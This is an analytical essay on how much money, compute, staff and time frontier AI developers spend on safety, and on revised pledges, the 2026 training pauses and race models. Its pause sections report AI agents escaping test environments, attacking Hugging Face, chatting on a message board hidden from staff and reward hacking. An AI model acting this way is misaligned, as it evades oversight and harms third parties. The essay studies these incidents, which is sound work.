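AI shares fell in autumn 2026, which made it harder for developers to raise money. Anthropic had already turned much of its potential slack into cash by selling shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It keeps that money even though investors valued the company at $1.4 trillion by early December.

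OpenAI was more exposed. It was still trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and had given investors more time to decide. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. The greater danger is that investors won't commit at all. A lower valuation alone would not be a serious obstacle, since OpenAI's owners would give up about 2 percent of the company at $1 trillion, compared with 1.6 percent at $1.25 trillion. Even if OpenAI raises the $20 billion, the money covers only about five months of spending at the 2026 rate.

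Lenders had been generous before the fall. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres. Lenders arranged much of it before the company's revenue surged, so they were relying on future sales. This potential slack depends on lenders' confidence, which every developer can lose at the same time. Both companies also plan to borrow more, and Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries in ordinary workplaces rose after their owners took on debt.

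### Developers inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs can draw on parent companies with large profits from other businesses, but those parents are also spending heavily. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put capital spending by the largest data-centre owners at $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion over the year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that capital spending takes most of these owners' operating profits.

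The parent companies have an advantage because they own their chips and can move them between uses. Google, for example, could move chips from its cloud customers to DeepMind, or the reverse. About half of Google's computing power for AI serves its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with services such as recommendations. As in Antle and Eppen's model, a rich company can leave one of its departments short. Neither parent reports in its accounts how much its AI developers have to spare.

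### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates of computing power for December 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Best estimate, H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
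| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

The totals have risen quickly since then. Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has tripled each year, and it planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

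Developers use their computing power to test research ideas, train new models, and run finished models for customers, which is called inference. In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between inference and the other two uses. Using reported company projections, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so research and training took about 60 percent of the total. That share may have fallen since, because Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the following year and its customers use a lot of inference.

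A developer with thousands of busy chips can still have some slack, because it can stop one job and start another. But it may not control all of those chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when partners such as Amazon or Microsoft run a developer's models on their own clouds, the developer may be unable to switch the partners' chips to research.

There was clear evidence that computing power was scarce for most of 2026. The price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent by May, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent data-centre capacity from SpaceX, which owns a competing developer. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Anthropic's spending on computing rose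 from 48 to 58 percent of its revenue in three months.

The chip shortage may be easing. In early December, The Information, which first reported OpenAI's $45 billion forecast in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), also ran a headline about unsold servers and falling rental rates. A slump could make chips easier to get just as money becomes harder to raise.

### Time and people

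Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025. By early September 2026 it had released four successors, Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, about ten weeks apart on average. Version numbers are a loose measure, since one release may change much more than another.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers a better one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

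If the estimate is right, a fixed testing period protects less than it used to. If a developer tests each model for six weeks while training the next one, doubling the speed of progress doubles how far the next model advances beyond the tested one in that time. METR's review took about 11 weeks, slightly longer than the average gap between Opus models.

No leading developer seems to publish testing times consistently. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models. These figures suggest that testing periods have become shorter, but they cover different kinds of work, so it is unclear by how much.

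There also seems to be no sound public count of safety staff. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at OpenAI and Anthropic, from which researchers could count openings for safety work. But job postings don't show how employees spend their time, and an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions may be both improving the product and making it safer.

### How much goes to safety

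The best disclosed figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's own. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research that AI systems themselves carried out took about 12 percent.

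The 6 percent is a share of Anthropic's research and development computing power. If research and development took 50 to 60 percent of the company's total computing power, safety's share of the total was 3 to 3.6 percent, or $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion a year at the third-quarter rate of spending. This assumes that one week in July was typical, which only Anthropic could confirm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX don't appear to have published a comparable figure, and there seems to be no reliable outside estimate for any of them.

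Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check whether developers have slowed down. Companies would log every computing job and separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. Serving customers counts as "everything else", so a company could do well on this measure without doing any safety research. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That may be accurate enough to detect a slowdown, but an error of six percentage points would be as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported.

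The share of computing that a developer spends on safety is uncertain because some work serves both safety and products. Suppose a developer has 100 units of research computing. It spends 6 on studying how models might deceive people and 10 on training its next model to follow instructions reliably, which customers also want. It could report a safety share of 6 or 16 percent, depending on whether it counts the training as safety work. Either figure may also leave out the computing used to check customers' requests for signs of misuse, which may be recorded as inference rather than research.

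Krasnovsky's warning about shares of a growing total applies here too. If a developer's computing power quadruples in a year and its safety teams' allocation only doubles, a 6 percent share falls to 3 percent. A larger model that can do many more things probably needs a good deal more testing, though not necessarily four times as much.

### What 1 percent and 5 percent would come to

If Anthropic spent $40 billion a year on computing power, 1 percent of that power would cost $400 million, almost as much as the company spent on all computing in 2023. Five percent would cost $2 billion, or about 3 percent of its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate.

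The real cost depends on where the chips come from. If half of Anthropic's computing power serves customers, each dollar spent on that half brings in about $3.40 of revenue.

| | 1 percent | 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost a year, if Anthropic can rent more chips at its average price | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
| Revenue lost a year, if it takes the chips from customers | $1.4 billion | $6.8 billion |

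The figure in the second row is probably too high, because Anthropic would turn away its least valuable work first. It could also take the chips from research on new abilities and lose future revenue instead. Either way, safety teams compete for chips with people who can point to paying customers or better models, so the safety teams' allocation is much easier to question when chips are scarce.

### Which resource limits safety work

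The claim that these companies have plenty of money but little time is about right for Anthropic. OpenAI is also short of time, but it will need to raise more money soon. Even so, $2 billion a year is small compared with OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget. A lack of money would limit safety work only if managers had to cut everything, though a financing crisis might force them to.

A company can turn money into computing power fairly quickly. Anthropic did so in the third quarter by paying extra for short-term capacity. More chips help safety researchers only if they have enough people to use them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation for progress in AI software that makes the same point:

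progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI systems. If safety research follows the same equation, which nobody has established, giving a team five times as many chips but no more labour would only about double its progress, while giving it five times as much of both would raise its progress fivefold. New researchers take months to find and train. AI agents can supply labour sooner, but somebody has to check their work, and the people best able to do that are already busy with the next release.

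Developers can't buy more time before a fixed release date. They can only postpone the release, which could be expensive. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, or nearly 14 percent a month. If a one-month delay set all of that growth back by a month, revenue would be about 12 percent lower, a loss of some $8 billion a year at the current rate. The loss would be smaller in practice because old models would keep selling, but it could still exceed the price of 5 percent of the company's chips.

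Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to agree that time is the problem. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic could in principle slow down on its own, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's filing that it won't.

Time therefore seems to limit safety work the most, followed by experienced people, chips and then money. The evidence for this order is indirect, because no developer has published a list of the safety work it left undone. A developer could check this order by recording, each time its staff shortened or skipped a safety test, whether they lacked chips, people or time before the release.

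## What frontier AI developers have done with safety work under pressure

A developer with money and chips to spare may still use them for something other than safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to set aside resources or to hold back dangerous models, and have since rewritten or apparently failed to keep some of those promises. They have also halted valuable work when no law required them to. Most of the public evidence concerns these two companies, so it may not apply to Google DeepMind or Meta.

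### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to study how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the problem and promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

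That promise could mean very different amounts of computing power. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and then tripled its total every year, reaching 2,700 units by July 2026. A fifth of the original 100 would be 20 units, or 0.7 percent of the 2026 total, while a fifth of the 2026 total would be 540 units. The wording supports the smaller amount, but a reader could easily remember only the "20 percent". OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the computing power over the four years, so it could give the team very little at first without clearly breaking its word.

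Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never received anything close to the 20 percent of computing power the company had promised it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Chips were scarce throughout the industry at the time, and the team had to compete for them with ChatGPT's customers and with the researchers training the next model.

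Leike resigned that month. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to products. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that OpenAI disputed the claim about products. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its members to other groups. It doesn't appear to have published how much computing power the team had used. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter accusing both companies of putting product launches ahead of long-term safety.

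Much of this evidence comes from people who had lost an argument inside the company, several of them anonymous. Leike also soon joined a competitor, Anthropic. But he would have had less reason to leave if his team had been getting the chips it needed, and OpenAI could have answered the reports by publishing a figure for the team's computing power.

If the reports are right, the team's experience fits Cyert and March's view of the firm as a coalition, because a team preparing for systems that don't exist yet is poorly placed to resist cuts. OpenAI was short of chips, but its managers still decided which teams would go without them.

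### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop or release. Under the original version, the company could release a model only if the remaining risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. OpenAI replaced that version in April 2025 and added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, it would

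- confirm that the risks had really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter than the first sentence suggests, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. They may also become easier to meet as the situation gets worse. If one developer has already released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the risk, and a third even less. The last condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but only relative to the rival's. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale and a careless competitor's rate 4, OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective.

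Time was probably the scarce resource. As The Decoder noted, the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had sharply shortened its safety reviews. A developer that stops to build safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, and OpenAI presented the provision as a way to respond to changes in the industry.

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew immediate criticism. Other critics thought the whole framework was too loose. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows developers' safety policies, called the standard for high-risk models "super vague" because it was unclear how much assurance would be enough. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows, and concluded that it does not ensure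 that any risk will be mitigated.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the provision. The provision is therefore much stronger evidence that the company feared what competition might do than that competition had already forced it to lower its safeguards.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 no longer contains that promise.

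| | Before the revision | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready for a dangerous model | Anthropic would pause | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain situations |
| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Security against thieves backed by governments | Promised for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public account of the risks | Reports tied to particular models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
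| Future safety goals | Required safeguards, many of them undefined | A public list of goals that are not "hard commitments" |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a model that could greatly speed up research, or will soon have one, and no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own safeguards were at least as good. Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one of these competitors cannot make that case. Anthropic has thus dropped the promise for the situation in which competitive pressure would be greatest, while keeping it for situations in which delay would set it back relatively little.

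Anthropic's reason was that the danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, though Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". But Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company needed flexibility because of competitive pressure, according to Voss.

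Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in the post announcing the revision. Its safety thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. It also doubted that it could meet the highest security standard alone. A report by the research organization RAND had called that standard "currently not possible" and said that developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

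Anthropic said that it had put its existing protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, so money doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. It was short of time to gather evidence and short of security expertise that it couldn't simply buy.

The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2023 version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency, but Anthropic broadened the exception in 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025, when it first put its third level of safeguards into effect, it decided that this level need not protect against sophisticated insiders.

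Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are convincing. For example, few insiders could steal a model, while the main biological danger at that level came from large numbers of outside users. But the series of changes resembles Dekker's history of the greasing intervals, in which each extension made sense to the people who approved it. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, though the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix on competitors.

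Williams and Freund, who work at the research organization GovAI, initially disliked the revision but came to view it more favourably. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a commitment it wouldn't follow. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They still worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing its own work. Among other things, they suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. That would turn part of its slack into a buffer that managers couldn't quietly divert to other work.

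### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the framework committed the company to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further protections.

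According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold, apparently before the run had started, and that run was still on hold on 18 August. Some reports, including Voss's, describe this slightly differently, saying that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run. Smaller training runs and product work continued.

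OpenAI also continued some training and testing of Astra under stricter security. A strict reader of the framework might say that OpenAI should have stopped all of this work, while OpenAI could reply that it had found only that Astra *may* have reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, which it had relied on as the foundation of its safety policy as recently as May. OpenAI has since released Astra.

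The pause mainly delayed work. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it had to check each kind of work before restarting it. The new safeguards also used computing power. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent as much as the work it monitored, a figure unrelated to the 20 percent it promised in 2023. If the monitored work took a quarter of the company's research computing power, monitoring would take another 5 percent, close to the 6 percent of its research computing power that Anthropic reported using for safety in July.

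Until then, OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and its agents had exchanged notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know about. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune that keeping track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". His criticism seems fair, though he had good reason to be angry. OpenAI expanded its monitoring within weeks of deciding to, so a lack of resources doesn't seem to explain the delay.

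On 20 September, despite the first set of fixes, another agent reached the internet, this time through a service that looks up website addresses, and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI acknowledged a gap in its network controls and again stopped training its most advanced models. OpenAI said it would resume only after closing the gap and attacking its own system to look for others. Condon (2026) adds in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to pause again as AI develops.

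Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in some cases because an outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open. According to Axios, Anthropic said in mid-August that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. The two statements may be consistent, since the pause covered only part of the training, but someone who read only the first would probably have thought that nothing had stopped.

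Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its promise to pause. A company can evidently do more than its written commitments require, as well as less.

Critics disagreed about how much the pauses meant. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considered OpenAI's pause a positive sign. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing. Gizmodo was more sceptical, pointing to continuing market competition.

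The pauses may also have served the companies' commercial interests. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Both companies were preparing to go public, and investors might worry more about another attack than about a two-week delay. That wouldn't make the pauses less useful, but it is a reason not to expect one when the danger is less visible.

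### Work that Anthropic stopped before the attacks

Anthropic had made several costly decisions before the July incidents. In February, it noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was learning to earn rewards without doing its assigned tasks properly (reward hacking). The company threw away three days of training and restarted from an earlier point.

By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to decide what to do with each one, and the reviewers had too little spare capacity to keep up. In April, the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system, and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks it was using. Even afterwards, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

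Anthropic also ran an experiment that provides unusually direct evidence that neglecting such checks can make a model more dangerous. It trained a model on 80 real tasks that allowed reward hacking. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons if doing so satisfied a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the experiment used a concentrated dose of bad tasks, it doesn't show how much harm a few would do among thousands of good ones. Anthropic was also testing its own methods.

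Staff were the scarce resource, so starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. This is good evidence that the company had slack in its workforce and could use it, but weaker evidence of lasting growth in safety staff, because the reassignment was temporary. Several senior people left OpenAI in 2026, including the head of safety systems and a former leader of safety teams. Axios doesn't report their reasons.

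Anthropic concentrated its safety effort on its own systems and gave too little attention to outside evaluations, where the July break-ins happened. A large safety effort can leave an important gap if nobody realizes that part of the work is dangerous.

### Delayed and restricted releases

Developers have sometimes finished a model and then held it back. In summer 2025, OpenAI twice postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, the second time for extra safety tests. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* explains that a company can't take such a model back after releasing it. OpenAI released the model that August. In spring 2026, Anthropic chose not to release its new Mythos model to the public. Both companies now give some models to selected partners first, which lets them earn money and learn about problems before a wider release.

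In June 2026, Anthropic shut off access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the White House ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Because the government forced the withdrawal, it is weak evidence of how much safety Anthropic would choose on its own.

A delay also helps only if the developer uses the time well. Holding back a model for six weeks to test it creates a safety buffer. But a company whose model is late because it lacks chips to serve it gives up nothing by calling the delay a safety measure. OpenAI's announcements of August and September are more convincing than most because they describe what the company changed while work was stopped.

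### Grades from outside reviewers

Independent reviewers have given AI companies mediocre grades for their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each and Google DeepMind a C in the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. The institute wants developers to slow down, which may make it a strict grader, but outside experts assigned the grades.

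Another group, SaferAI, rates developers' risk policies. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0* attributes a fall in Anthropic's score, from 2.2 to 1.9, to the February 2026 revision. That seems to be a mistake, since SaferAI announced the same fall after Anthropic's October 2024 revision, so the lower score isn't evidence of SaferAI's view of the 2026 changes.

These grades came before the pauses of 2026, and they depend heavily on what companies publish. Much of the recent trouble happened during internal testing. Alan Chan of GovAI told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that developers often run unreleased models with key safeguards switched off, and that published safety tests may not reflect how companies use the models. There is sometimes a good reason to switch safeguards off, because evaluators can't measure how well a model hacks if a filter blocks every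 attempt. But a company could publish an excellent policy for released models and still be careless with unreleased ones.

### Three explanations

People who follow the industry explain the broken and weakened promises in different ways. Competition may have left developers no slack for more safety work. Leaders may have had slack but preferred to use it for other things. Or the companies may have designed their promises so badly that even a careful developer would have had to change them.

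The 2026 pauses are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition leaves developers no room for safety work. If it did, a developer would cut safety work when rivals caught up, restore it when it gained a lead, and be unable to stop valuable training for weeks. OpenAI stopped training twice in a quarter when it was losing money heavily and earning less than Anthropic. It is more plausible that competition limits how long and how completely a developer can stop. Both companies' pauses left much of their work running, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes pressure on both to keep improving their models to justify their valuations.

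If leaders preferred other uses, safety work should lack resources even while the company finds them for other projects, and should get them quickly once leaders change their minds. The reports about the 20 percent pledge fit this pattern, as does OpenAI's expansion of monitoring within weeks of the attack. Cyert and March would have called OpenAI's response problemistic search, because the company looked for a solution only after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's reassignment of engineers shows that its leaders had the same freedom to choose, but they acted before the break-ins.

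If bad design explains why safety promises fail, vague or unachievable promises should be dropped while specific, achievable ones survive. This is close to what happened at Anthropic, which kept the protections it had already built and dropped requirements that it had never fully defined or couldn't meet alone. OpenAI's 20 percent pledge was also badly designed, since the company didn't say what the percentage referred to in later years. But bad design can be deliberate. OpenAI could have cleared up the ambiguity in one sentence, and a company that wants to be free to change its plans has a reason to be vague.

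| Case | What was scarce | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 percent pledge | Chips | Leaders preferred other uses, helped by loose wording |
| OpenAI's provision for careless rivals | Time | Fear of future competition |
| Anthropic's revised policy | Time, evidence and security expertise | Bad design, along with fear of future competition |
| Anthropic's spring reassignments | Staff | Leaders had room and used it for safety |
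| The August and September pauses | Time | Leaders had room, but used it mostly after incidents |

A broken pledge alone is weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others. Suppose the three are equally likely at first, and a company would break its pledge 80 percent of the time if competition left it no room and 60 percent of the time under either of the others. Learning that it broke the pledge raises the probability that competition left it no room only from 33 to 40 percent (0.8 ÷ 2.0). The change should be smaller still at a company with plenty of money, because such a company is less likely to have had no room. Managers with slack can pay for safety work, but they may decide not to.

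Neither company has published records of refused requests for chips, which would be much better evidence. If OpenAI refused its superalignment team's request in the same week that it gave chips to an optional product, its leaders had slack. Competition would look more important if every group that lost chips was working on something the company needed to survive.

OpenAI's monitoring offers another test. Rasmussen expected safety campaigns to hold a margin only as long as people kept them up, and monitoring that costs a fifth as much as the work it covers will be tempting to cut after a quiet year. Every quarter, OpenAI could report that cost as a percentage, along with how much of its work it monitors. It would look like drift if both figures fell without better monitoring technology or a change in the danger.

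## Can one developer keep its safety margins alone, or only under shared rules?

The pauses of 2026 suggest that a developer can widen its safety margin alone for a few weeks. Keeping it wide for years is harder if rivals use the time to get ahead, and how much harder depends on what the developer would gain by hurrying.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or hasty. A careful winner causes a disaster 5 percent of the time and a hasty one 20 percent. A developer that loses, or that wins and causes a disaster, gets nothing. Two equally careful developers each win half the time, so each expects 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. Two hasty ones each expect 40. If a hasty developer beats a careful one 80 percent of the time, the full set of payoffs is:

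| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 47.5, B 47.5 | A 19, B 64 |
| A is hasty | A 64, B 19 | A 40, B 40 |

A and B are in the same position as the two shopkeepers who opened on Sundays. Each does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry. As a result, each ends up 7.5 worse off than if both had been careful, and a disaster is four times as likely.

If a hasty developer beats a careful one only 55 percent of the time, care is the better choice whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival, a developer expects 47.5 from care and 44 from haste. Against a hasty rival, it expects 42.75 from care and 40 from haste. Neither developer then needs a rule to make it careful. If the hasty developer wins between about 58 and 59 percent of the time, each does best by copying the other, so both can stay careful or both can stay hasty.

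Care can also be the better strategy when haste keeps its full 80 percent advantage, if another part of the race changes. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| What changes | Either outcome can last | Care is better whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| A hasty winner's chance of disaster (20% above) | 41% to 62% | Above 62% |
| What second place pays (0 above) | 55 to 70 | Above 70 |
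| Damages a winner pays for a disaster (0 above) | 122 to 233 | Above 233 |

Whether one developer can keep its safety margins alone may depend most on how much second place is worth. It is worth a lot at present, since OpenAI's quarterly revenue is more than half of Anthropic's. But some people think it will soon be worth very little, because they expect that the first company to automate AI research will leave everyone else behind.

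The first row is more surprising because even a selfish developer avoids haste if it is dangerous enough. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the usual name for this kind of trap and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger. In the worked race, the trap exists only when haste is fairly safe for the firm that hurries. But developers act on their own estimates. If one puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent and the other at 50 percent, the first will hurry and the second will have to decide how to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. The problem grows with the number of developers. If each of ten independently has a 10 percent chance of badly underestimating the danger, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one does.

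### Teams, hostility and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models developers who can choose any level of precaution instead of just two. Each of *n* teams draws a capability *c* at random between 0 and *μ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability matters much more than skipping precautions.

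Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* measures hostility. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cost is an extra chance *d* of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins 1 time in *n*. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

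*s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*), or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*

The next table uses the paper's formulas with *μ* = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

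Halving the hostility between teams reduces the danger in every case where there is any. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can then see when a gamble is worthwhile. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With a lead of 0.3, the leader takes 30 percent of full precautions if *e* = 1 and 60 percent if *e* = 0.5. A developer with a comfortable lead can keep a wide safety margin, but loses it as others catch up.

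Some of these results depend on the simplifying assumptions that teams choose once and cannot react to one another, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In a later model by Nicholas Emery-Xu and others, revealing capabilities usually makes a race safer, except when the race is highly competitive and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The finding about hostility seems sturdier, because it holds in any model where less hostile teams mind losing less. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the two companies' intense rivalry, so real developers may be some way from *e* = 0.

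### When more resources make the race safer

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model don't have budgets, so the model can't show whether slack helps. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its stock into speed, and the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe rises.

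Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from building AGI, and extra resources make catastrophe less likely. Above that number, they expect to lose by building it but race anyway, and extra resources make catastrophe more likely. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda suggesting a combination of policies to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

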